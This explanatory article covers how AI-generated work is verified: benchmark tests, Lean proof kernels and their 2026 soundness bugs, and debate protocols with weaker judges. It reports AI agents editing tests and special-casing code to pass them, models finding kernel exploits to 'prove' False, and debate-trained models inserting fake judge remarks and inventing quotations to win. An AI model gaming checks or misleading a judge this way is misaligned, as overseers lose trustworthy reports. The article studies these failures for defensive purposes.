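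The problem also affects published scores. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 passed 91.2% of the tasks in one benchmark under the usual conditions and 82.0% under stricter ones. Cursor blames such gaps on agents exploiting the test conditions, for example by finding the known fix instead of working one out.

Even a program that passes good tests may not be what its users want. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected changes written by humans. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, but others failed to fix the problem or broke other code. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback,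 a chance that human developers normally have.

### Remedies and their costs

Hiding the tests from agents is the most direct remedy. In *ImpossibleBench*, this cut successful cheating to almost zero, but agents also did worse on the ordinary tasks. Giving agents read-only access restored their performance on those tasks and stopped them from editing the tests, but it didn't stop them from adding special cases to their programs.

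Hidden tests can also raise false alarms. OpenAI points out that tests from open-source projects can be too strict because their developers wrote them for one particular fix, so a valid program that solves the problem differently fails. Tests also don't stay hidden forever. OpenAI explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it stopped using the benchmark partly because models had increasingly seen its material in training.

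People can also accidentally fit a checker to a fixed set of tests. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) damaged correct work in known ways and repaired their checkers until the checkers rejected all 209 damaged versions. When they froze the checkers and damaged the work in new ways, the checkers missed 23.3% of the damaged versions. The earlier miss rate of zero showed that they had fixed the errors they knew about.

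Fresh random tests avoid much of this. A tester could generate new C programs for every check and compare the results with those of a trusted compiler, and a table of stored answers would fail. But the tester needs a trusted way to find the right answer for each new input, or at least a property that every right answer must have.

Random inputs also have to trigger the fault. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) describes a program that was supposed to copy one list into another but made both names refer to the same list. The error appeared only when a test copied a list, changed one version and checked the other. The program passed all 16 generated tests, which were too short to do this, but failed 4 of 8 reference tests.

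Using several different checkers helps if an answer has to satisfy all of them. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that adding such a checker can never increase the number of wrong answers accepted, though it can increase false alarms. In the example where 1% of attempts are right, suppose a second checker also misses 2% of wrong answers. If the two checkers' misses are unrelated, the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 34% to 96%. If the second checker accepts half of the wrong answers that the first one missed, the share rises only to 50%.

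Taking a majority vote over repeated checks does not always catch more errors than a single check. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* compared one call to a language-model judge with a majority vote over nine calls. On a set of mathematics problems, voting increased the share of wrong answers that were accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of science questions, it reduced that share by a quarter.

Limiting the number of attempts loses few right answers when the system can solve a task easily. In the mixture of easy and impossible tasks, a limit of five attempts yields 97% of the right answers that unlimited attempts would, and 11% of the accepted answers are wrong. With a limit of 50, 40% are wrong. But on tasks where only 1% of attempts are right, a limit of five would lose nearly all the right answers.

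A limit works better if the agent can also give up. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for a person's help, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks fell from 54% to 9%, with a fairly small loss of performance on ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. This approach also requires someone to handle the tasks that the agents hand back.

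## Machine-checked proofs and independent proof checkers

Tests cover only some inputs, so a system that keeps trying may find a wrong program that passes them all. A formal proof covers every case, and a computer can check each of its steps. Proof assistants are programs for writing and checking such proofs, and Lean is the most popular one for AI work.

A person, a search program or a language model can find a Lean proof. Lean turns it into an explicit expression, the proof term, which contains every logical step. A fairly small program called the kernel then checks the steps one by one. The proof term is a certificate, so it doesn't matter how the proof was found. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a bug in the tools that help to write proofs can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

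### Two tiny proofs

This Lean theorem states that if "*p* and *q*" is true, then "*q* and *p*" is true:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement, and the rest is the proof. The name `h` stands for a proof of "*p* and *q*". Its two halves are `h.1`, which proves *p*, and `h.2`, which proves *q*. The angle brackets join them in the opposite order. The kernel checks that the first half of the new pair proves *q* and the second proves *p*, as the statement requires. Lean would reject `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` because its first half proves *p* instead of *q*.

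Some proofs are calculations:

```
example : 1 + 1 = 2 := by rfl
```

Here `rfl` is the proof that the two sides are the same. Lean builds whole numbers from 0 by repeatedly taking the next number, so both sides come out as "the next number after the next number after 0".

Real proofs can have millions of steps, but checking them is still fairly quick. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* page reports that one independently written kernel checked all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 37 minutes.

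### What a user still has to trust

A Lean user relies on the kernel, the axioms, any compiled code that a proof uses, and the match between the formal statement and the intended one.

*The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaboration in algebra, defines a soundness bug as one that lets the kernel accept a proof of False, a statement that is never true. Any other statement follows from False, so one such bug is enough to "prove" anything. Developers therefore try to keep kernels small. Lean handles recursion outside its kernel, so users don't have to trust that code, whereas the kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant, must also check that recursive definitions terminate.

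Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof. The command `#print axioms` lists the ones a theorem depends on. Three are standard, including one that allows a proof to pick an element from any nonempty collection. An unfinished step, which Lean users mark with `sorry`, also appears in the list.

But the list doesn't include assumptions written into the theorem itself. A theorem that begins "if this lemma holds" can have a clean list even though nobody has proved the lemma. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project to formalise part of a famous result about quantum computing. Its researchers turned an unproved premise into such an assumption, and they note that only other checks and mathematical review can catch these. Another change to the project relaxed the axiom check so that an unfinished proof would pass, and an audit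 found the change 14 minutes later.

Lean can also run a long calculation as compiled code and accept the result as an axiom. This is much faster than having the kernel work through the steps, but the user has to trust the compiler. Independent kernels can't check these results because they have no access to the compiler. Since version 4.29, the list of axioms has shown each of these calculations separately.

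*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a fault outside Lean's kernel. While using GPT-5.6 to review code, the company's researchers found a way to make Lean's editor show its usual check marks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The fault was in a low-level function for cutting up text, whose compiled version didn't match its mathematical definition.

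Programs proved correct also depend on compiled code. kirancodes.me's *Who watches the watchers* describes a bug in Lean's runtime, the code that supports a program while it runs. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file could make a program write more data than would fit in the memory it had set aside.

### How independent kernels check the same proof

A user who checks a proof with only one kernel has to assume that the kernel is correct. If a proof must pass two kernels, only one of them needs to be correct, because the correct one will reject a false proof.

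The best-known independent kernel is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. In Morrison and Bailey (2024), a discussion among Lean developers, Bailey credits the support of the Lean FRO, which develops Lean. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean is written in Lean, so its developers can use Lean to prove it correct. Breitner (2026) reports that by February 2026 the Kernel Arena was testing five kernels, of which the official one, nanoda and lean4lean were complete.

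Lean's *Comparator* is a tool for checking a proof from an untrusted source. It works like this:

1. The user writes a trusted file that contains the statement but no proof.
2. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which stops the submitted code from changing anything else on the computer.
3. An export program writes out the definitions and proof terms as data that a kernel can read without running any of the submitted code.
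4. Comparator checks that the submission proves exactly the user's statement, with the same definitions, and uses only permitted axioms.
5. Each kernel that the user has chosen checks the exported proof.

An earlier version of the Lean manual said that comparator used only the official kernel, but the current version recommends a "paranoid" setting that uses several kernels. Lean now comes with nanoda and lean4lean, as well as con-leche and con-ron, two kernels that the manual describes as verified. The manual also treats any unreviewed AI-written proof as potentially malicious.

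*Nonexistence of a Strongly Regular Graph with Parameters (266,45,0,9)* (2026) proves that no network of 266 points can meet three conditions: each point has 45 neighbours, connected points have no neighbours in common, and any two unconnected points have exactly nine in common. After the proof passed Lean, the researchers exported it with everything it depends on and checked it again with nanoda, a second kernel. They caution that this reduces reliance on one kernel but doesn't rule out faults in the export program, the second kernel or the hardware. Every independent kernel reads the export program's output, so they all depend on it.

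### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026, the official kernel and an older version of nanoda accepted a false proof about the rule from the contest problem described earlier. The rule is to halve an even number, or triple an odd number and add 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 under this rule.

On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with AI assistance and with no steps marked as unfinished. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False and reported the bug. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers as saying that they pushed a fix within an hour. They released the corrected version, Lean 4.32.2, the same day.

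The proof relied on two unrelated bugs. The official kernel skipped a check on part of one complicated kind of definition. nanoda made that check, but it failed to verify a name in a different kind of expression. The proof placed an expression that the old nanoda would accept in the part of the definition that the official kernel did not check. Lean's ordinary front end would have rejected the faulty definition, so the proof used a program that sent it straight to the kernel. In its release notes, Lean (2026) warned that the bug could be exploited even through comparator.

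Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed about a week before Gopinathan's report. A user with the latest nanoda would therefore have caught the false proof. lean4lean would not have caught it, because the developers had ported the official kernel's handling of these definitions, including the bug. Work on proving lean4lean correct had not yet covered this part.

Kumar believes the timing of the two bug reports was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that the reports came at about the same time because models had become good enough to find the bugs.

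### Independence when a model searches for bugs

The two bugs were unrelated, so the kernels would hardly ever have failed together on ordinary proofs. But a model searching for a proof that passes both kernels needs to find only one, however rare such proofs are.

Under this kind of search, what matters is whether both kernels have a usable bug at the same time. Suppose each has one on 10% of days, independently of the other. Both then have one on 1% of days, or three to four days a year. If the bugs can be combined in one proof, as they could in July, a strong enough model could get a false proof accepted on those days. In this example, the second kernel reduces the exposure only by a factor of ten. Users who delay updates lengthen the overlap, as happened with the old version of nanoda.

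Kernels can also share mistakes without sharing code. Separately written programs are usually meant to follow a common specification, but Lean has no complete mathematical description of its rules. Thomas, a Lean programmer who co-wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, complains that they are implicitly "whatever the kernel accepts". Anyone who writes a new kernel may therefore have to consult the official one on difficult points, and could copy its errors.

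### More bugs, and what the developers changed

The Collatz case was one of several in 2026. On July 22, Lean (2026) had released a fix for another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could use that bug only by running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, so comparator was safe.

In August, Lean (2026) listed five soundness problems fixed in version 4.33.0, including the two from July. Two of the five could let a false proof pass comparator if comparator used only the official kernel.

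OpenAI's internal models then found three more ways to prove False, which Lean (2026) fixed in version 4.34.0 on September 14. In one, the kernel's cache of earlier comparisons made some results depend on the order of the comparisons. In another, the kernel continued when it should have rejected an expression. The last involved a counter that could overflow on a computer with at least 18 GB of free memory.

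These bugs affected the kernels differently:

| Bug | Official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collatz, July | Affected | Not affected, but an older version had a separate bug | Affected through ported code |
| Order of comparisons, September | Affected | Caught both known exploits | Not reported |
| Missing rejection, September | Affected | Also accepted the false proof | Believed unaffected |
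| Counter overflow, September | Affected | Not affected | Uses the same runtime, which had the bug |

The nanoda kernel didn't help with the missing rejection, even though Bailey had written it separately in another language, but lean4lean probably did. The opposite was true for the counter overflow, because lean4lean runs on Lean's own runtime and nanoda doesn't. This is a good reason to use both, and to check what each kernel shares with the official one instead of just counting kernels.

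Only deliberately constructed input could trigger the three September bugs, so they are no reason to doubt ordinary proofs by people trying to get them right. But they matter a great deal if a model gets a reward for any proof that Lean accepts.

The developers have also added safeguards that would limit the damage from future bugs. The kernel now checks some of the rules it generates for new definitions, and it won't calculate numbers larger than 128 MB unless a user raises the limit. Lean also requires a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in older versions could lead to false results. After the Collatz case, the Lean FRO promised to invest in more testing and more independent kernels.

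Thomas and Max, who wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, have bet $256 on whether these defences will be enough. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated proof that passes comparator and takes at least 48 hours to expose, despite attention from at least two experienced Lean programmers. Max expects developers to train models on Lean proofs and thinks these models will learn to cheat. Max points out that it is unclear whether OpenAI's models found their bugs in a deliberate search or while cheating in training.

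Thomas also expects models to produce false proofs, but thinks experts would expose them quickly. A false proof has to pass through the exported file, which can't run code and which people can examine with many tools. For example, anyone who writes the faulty Collatz definition as ordinary Lean source code gets an error immediately. The Collatz proof is some evidence for Thomas's view, since both human reviewers and Claude could tell that it relied on a trick. But Kumar published it partly to promote a company that uses a rival checker, and did not try to hide the trick in millions of lines of code.

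### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A perfect kernel would still accept a correct proof of a statement that doesn't mean what its reader thinks.

Suppose a bank wants a proof that its software refuses any withdrawal that would take an account below zero. Someone writes the specification in Lean as "if balance − withdrawal < 0, refuse", using natural numbers. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at 0 and 100 − 150 = 0. The condition is never true, so software that pays out every withdrawal satisfies the specification. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, even though the bank loses money by paying out more than its customers have.

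Lean has similar conventions for other operations. For example, it defines 1/0 as 0. These conventions save mathematicians from proving at every step that a calculation makes sense, but they can change the meaning of a carelessly written statement.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) presents automatic checks for these faults in the problem sets that developers use to test AI provers. One check looks for risky operations such as division, tries to prove that each is safe, and reports any it can't prove safe. Others look for statements that are provably false, or that are true only because their conditions can never hold. These checks take little compute, but they don't test whether a statement matches what its writer intended. The researchers also used language models to compare the formal statements with the original problems, but people still had to verify what the models reported.

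Comparator stops a submission from changing the user's statement, but sometimes the user leaves part of the statement blank for the submission to fill in. In an example from the tool's documentation, the user asks for a proof that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is equivalent to a blank, expecting the blank to be filled with "true" or "false". A submission can instead fill it with the Riemann hypothesis and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so a person or another checker has to look at anything that fills a blank.

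### Formalising one task in two languages

A second translation can help catch a misreading. In the loan-covenant experiment described earlier, Hall and Eiers had two models translate each covenant and used a solver to compare the formulas. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, had a single model write each specification in two formal languages.

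One task was to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is no such position. A model wrote 30 specifications for this task. The most common version, which appeared eight times, was wrong because it allowed the answer −1 for every list. The correct version appeared only five times, so a vote would have chosen the wrong one.

Dai and colleagues' method starts with ten ordinary attempts at the specification. A program cuts these into pieces, which become the vocabulary of two new languages. Both languages can express all ten attempts, but the program cuts the attempts differently for each, so the model can't simply copy a formula's structure from one language to the other. The model then writes ten specifications in each language. The method accepts a specification only if a solver proves that it is equivalent to one in the other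 language.

The experiment used GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash, the latter both with and without extended reasoning, on two sets of programming tasks. Dai and colleagues looked at pairs of wrong specifications and counted how often both were wrong in exactly the same way:

| Set of tasks | Both in one ordinary language | One in each new language |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 25.2% | 21.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (harder) | 10.1% | 5.7% |

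So matching errors fell by about 13% on the first set and 43% on the second. This is a useful improvement, but the checks are still far from independent, because the versions in both languages come from the same ten attempts, and the same model reads the same task description each time. In most cases where the method accepted a wrong specification, all ten attempts were wrong. In the votes on 224 contest problems described earlier, changing the programming language also helped less than changing the model. Giving each formal language to a different model might therefore reduce matching errors further.

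The accepted specifications were better than those chosen by voting, but many were still wrong. Dai and colleagues tested whether each specification allowed correct outputs and ruled out the outputs of faulty programs. With GPT-5.4 mini on LiveCodeBench, 50% of the accepted specifications passed, compared with 28% for voting. The highest pass rate for any model and set of tasks was 81%. These tests can miss errors, so the share that is actually correct may be lower.

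The method also accepted specifications for far fewer tasks than voting did, 30% versus 73% on HumanEval+ and 9% versus 49% on LiveCodeBench. But the models' initial attempts included a specification that passed the tests for only 39% of HumanEval+ tasks and 13% of LiveCodeBench tasks, so voting must often have accepted a wrong one. The new method used about 1.4 times as many tokens as voting.

A mismatch can also show that the request is unclear. One task was to check whether a word, or any rotation of it, appears inside another word, but it didn't specify what to do if the first word was empty. Eight of the ten specifications in one language required the answer "no" for an empty word, while all ten in the other language required "yes". Each set of answers looked fairly certain by itself, and only the comparison showed that the person who wrote the task needed to clarify it.

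## Debate before a weaker judge

A proof checker needs a formal statement and a proof of every step. A long legal analysis or a plan for an experiment usually comes with neither, and the person who has to approve it may not be able to redo the work. In a debate, two strong models dispute an answer and narrow their disagreement to one small step. A judge, who can be a person or a weaker model, then checks only that step.

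### A sum that is too long for the judge

Suppose the judge can add two numbers but no more, and the task is to add eight numbers: 47, 12, 85, 33, 60, 21, 74 and 18. Model A reports a total of 360. The right total is 350, and model B disputes A's answer.

1. A has to give a total for each half of the list. It gives 177 for the first four numbers and 183 for the last four. The judge adds 177 and 183 and gets 360, as A reported.
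2. B has worked out that the first four numbers do add up to 177, so it disputes the 183.
3. A splits the 183 into 81 for 60 and 21, and 102 for 74 and 18. The judge confirms that 81 + 102 = 183.
4. B disputes the 102. The judge adds 74 and 18, gets 92, and rejects A's answer.

A can choose where to put the error but can't get rid of it, because if two parts add up to a wrong total, at least one of them is wrong. If A had reported the correct total, 350, with correct subtotals, B would have had nothing false to point to, and the last addition would have confirmed A's answer.

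The judge did three additions instead of seven. For a list of 1,048,576 numbers, the judge would do 20 instead of more than a million. The referee settling a dispute between two providers' runs of the same model saves work the same way.

The saving depends on B identifying which half contains the error. If only one pair in the list of 1,048,576 numbers is wrong, a B that chose halves at random would reach it on average once in 524,288 debates.

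The outcome also depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge gets one addition in 100 wrong, there is an 18% chance of at least one mistake in 20 additions, and a mistake can make an honest A lose. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) studied a similar problem for a person who questions a single model. Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to pass, but gives a true claim another chance to fail. Splitting a review into small checks therefore helps only if each check is sufficiently easier to do correctly than the full review. In their example with a matrix product, a person could meet the error targets with five small random checks, but not by spending the same effort on multiplying the matrices. They assumed, rather than measured, how hard each task would be for a person.

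### What debate can settle in theory

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate mainly as a way to train models. Two models state their answers and take turns making short statements, and the judge rewards only the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether this is true for a particular task and judge.

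The mathematical argument for debate replaces the judge with a program that runs in polynomial time. On its own, the program can answer the questions in P. If one model gives it a certificate, it can also confirm "yes" answers to questions in NP. Adding a second model to argue against the first lets the program judge some claims that may have no short certificate, such as the earlier claim that a 980 km round trip is the shortest. A proposes that trip, and B wins by naming a shorter one, which the judge checks by adding up the distances. If B always finds a shorter trip when there is one, A can win only by proposing the shortest.

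Irving and colleagues prove that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, as well as questions such as who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves if both sides play perfectly. The judge sees only one line of argument, much as a beginner can watch one game between two masters and count the score at the end.

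Interactive proofs, which use random challenges instead of an opponent, can check the same class of problems as debate, as Adi Shamir proved in 1990. But the checker needs the problem in exact mathematical form. Debate relies on an opponent to find the lie, so people can also debate in ordinary language, though the theorem then doesn't guarantee the outcome.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with handwritten digits. A judge that saw six randomly chosen pixels identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest player and a lying player took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name a digit in advance, the judge sided with the honest player 88.9% of the time. The players were search programs that could test their moves on the judge, so the result is weak evidence about arguments in words.

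### What each side has to compute

The PSPACE theorem assumes that both models have unlimited computing power. With realistic limits, an honest model could lose because it lacks the computing power to refute a lie. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, presents protocols that avoid this for a smaller class of problems. The honest model needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited power, and the judge needs much less. The model that argues for the right answer can therefore expect a higher reward than its opponent.

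These protocols require a lot of writing. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that proposes a large change to a program. The model would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any reasonable objection in advance. The judge would still examine only a small part of this documentation.

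In a debate that repeatedly splits a claim, like the one about the sum, a model doesn't have to write everything out. It fills in details only where its opponent objects, but the opponent has to know where to object.

### Errors that neither side can find

Suppose A claims that RSA-2048, the 617-digit number from an earlier section, is prime. B can run a quick test that shows it is not, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no published method can find them in a reasonable time. A splits the range that would have to contain the smaller factor into four parts and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these four claims is false, and neither model knows which. B has to choose a part to dispute, A splits that part again, and after enough rounds B is almost certainly disputing a true claim.

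Beth Barnes described this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments. The judge can't solve it by siding with B whenever B says it is sure there is an error somewhere, because B could then defeat any true claim by pretending to be sure.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that B doesn't have to find the error. In their version, A is the prover and B is the estimator:

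1. The prover splits its claim into a few smaller ones.
2. The estimator gives probabilities that these are true.
3. The prover picks one of the smaller claims and bets that its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator gives the number almost no chance of being prime and each of the four smaller claims a 75% chance of being true. Suppose the prover bets that one of these probabilities is too low, and the truth settles the bet at once. Three times out of four the claim is true and the prover gains 0.25. Otherwise it loses 0.75, so it gains nothing on average, and hiding an error where nobody can find it no longer helps. In the full protocol, the estimator's next round of probabilities settles each bet except the last, which a person settles. Later bets are worth more,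 so an estimator that misreports its probabilities at the start loses more than it gained once a person settles the last bet.

An honest prover can count on winning only if it can answer every smaller claim correctly and its argument is stable, meaning that slight doubts about the smaller claims cause only slight doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion's probability of being wrong is at most ρ × ε.

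Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears if 50 of those 200 turn out to show the opposite. If the 50 are chosen at random, each of the 200 has a 1 in 4 chance of being among them, so ρ is 4. A proof that needs all ten of its steps is less stable, because one wrong step invalidates it. If that step is equally likely to be any of the ten, each has a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 10.

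The average reward that the theorem guarantees an honest prover is about 1/ρ^(*d* + 1), where *d* is the number of rounds. With five rounds, this reward is about 1/4,096 for ρ = 4 and 1/1,000,000 for ρ = 10. Models would therefore learn slowly from such debates when the arguments are unstable.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments even if they are true. That makes it safe but of little use for long proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that models could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

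The guarantee against a dishonest prover does not need stability, but it holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. The bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of smaller claims in each round. That factor is 4,096 for four claims and about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a good enough estimator exists, because each step of its construction requires the right answers and so nobody can run it.

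The first version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and later became co-authors.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train a prover and an estimator with this protocol on questions about long texts. The models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what training can find, and say small scale is not the only cause. But their models had only about a billion parameters, so the experiment can't rule out that small scale alone caused the failure.

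### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Much of the early evidence on debate with language models came from tests in which the debaters could read a story and the judge couldn't. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, describes one such test. A debater can help such a judge just by quoting the story, so these tests don't show whether debate helps a judge who already has all the information.

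Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested that case with 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In the debates, a second copy of the strong model also said whether it agreed and why. Elasky and colleagues scored the judge from 0 to 100, weighting its accuracy on right and wrong solutions equally. They also read samples of the judges' answers to see how often a correct verdict included the judge's own check of the solution.

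| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over one-sided advice | Judge did its own check, one-sided advice | Judge did its own check, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 points (7.3 with simpler instructions) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
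| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's miss rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points and its false alarm rate hardly changed. In these pairings, the critic was also clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Because the same two pairings lacked both a stronger critic and a judge that reliably checked the critic's opinion, the experiment can't show which matters more.

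All the debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, including those in the two pairings where debate had no effect. To predict whether debate will help, a developer should therefore compare the critic's ability to check solutions with the judge's, not with the critic's own ability to produce them.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only that statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate. Adding a second adviser who also argued for its own solution didn't improve the judge's score on the programming problems, so the gain there came from the criticism, not just from more computing.

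With a useful critic, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own, so someone who trusted the critic could have used its verdict directly. The judge is worth having when the critic might lie, but Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree or disagree freely and did not reward it for winning. Their experiment therefore tests whether a judge can use honest help more than whether it can resist a dishonest debater.

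### Human judges and their earlier beliefs

Irving and colleagues worried that people might side with whichever model told them what they already believed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people across five experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions covered ten subjects in science and technology that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants began with a false belief about their subject.

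In the main debate condition, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. One copy had to defend the true statement and the other had to defend the false one. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one statement and answered the person's questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The rise was statistically significant, and debate clearly moved people away from their mistakes, but they ended up only a little more accurate than chance. The percentages fit a rise from 38 to 53 right answers among 92 people. With only two statements to choose from, 92 people guessing at random would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time.

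When groups read a debate and then voted, with confident members' votes counting more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further. In the combined data from the main condition and the discussion groups, people who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about a quarter of participants.

The results for model judges were mixed. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not statistically significant), and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The paper's title is therefore a little too sweeping. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the commercial models were right 85% to 93% of the time before the debate and had much less room to improve.

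Carro and colleagues also instructed the models to hold false beliefs. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. A model instructed to hold a belief may behave quite differently from a person who really holds it.

### Models that learn to exploit the judge

These experiments used debate only to check finished answers. When debate is used in training, the models also learn from the judge's verdicts, including the mistaken ones. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge never saw the right answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

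They first trained the model as a solver, with no critic. Its rewards kept rising, but its accuracy eventually fell. It had learned to add remarks that seemed to come from the judge or a critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to play both solver and critic. For each solution, the judge voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge now stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the solver's accuracy no longer collapsed. At its best, the solver got 74.7% of new problems right, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained with the right answers. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap:

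(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The gain of two percentage points is small, but preventing the collapse may matter more. On tasks without known answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials, its criticisms grew longer and longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long responses. Limiting it to 150 words fixed this, but such a limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained by debate will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. They mention a similar experiment in which solutions improved even as the critic learned to mislead the judge with baseless objections.

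Instructions to be honest had little lasting effect. The main instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but training rewarded it more for winning, and by the end it rarely conceded.

When the judge could not reason before answering and had to reply in under fifty words, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge. A reply made no difference with the normal judge, which fits what Elasky and colleagues found about later rounds.

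In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained critics with the right answers. The critics could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but they were slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. A critic can therefore spot an error and still fail to get the judge to reject it. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to change.

### Two copies of one model

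Irving and colleagues recommend using the same model for both sides so that neither is strong enough to tell lies the other can't refute. Elasky, Carro, Kenton and their colleagues all did this. The two copies have opposing goals, since one gains when the other loses, but their knowledge is not independent.

Debate is therefore best at exposing errors that one copy makes and the other can find, such as deliberate lies, careless slips and skipped steps. If both copies make the same error, the critic has no reason to point it out.

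Suppose the solver prepares the earlier loan schedule and both copies misread the interest rate. If the critic may agree, it approves the schedule and gives the judge another reason to accept it. If the critic can win only by objecting, it attacks something else, and the judge might reject the schedule for a bad reason. Either way, no one learns that the rate is wrong. Narrowing the dispute doesn't help, because the models never dispute the rate.

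In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critics approved wrong solutions more often than they invented faults in correct ones. Since the judges who benefited from debate were about as accurate as the critics, an error the critic missed usually got past the judge too.

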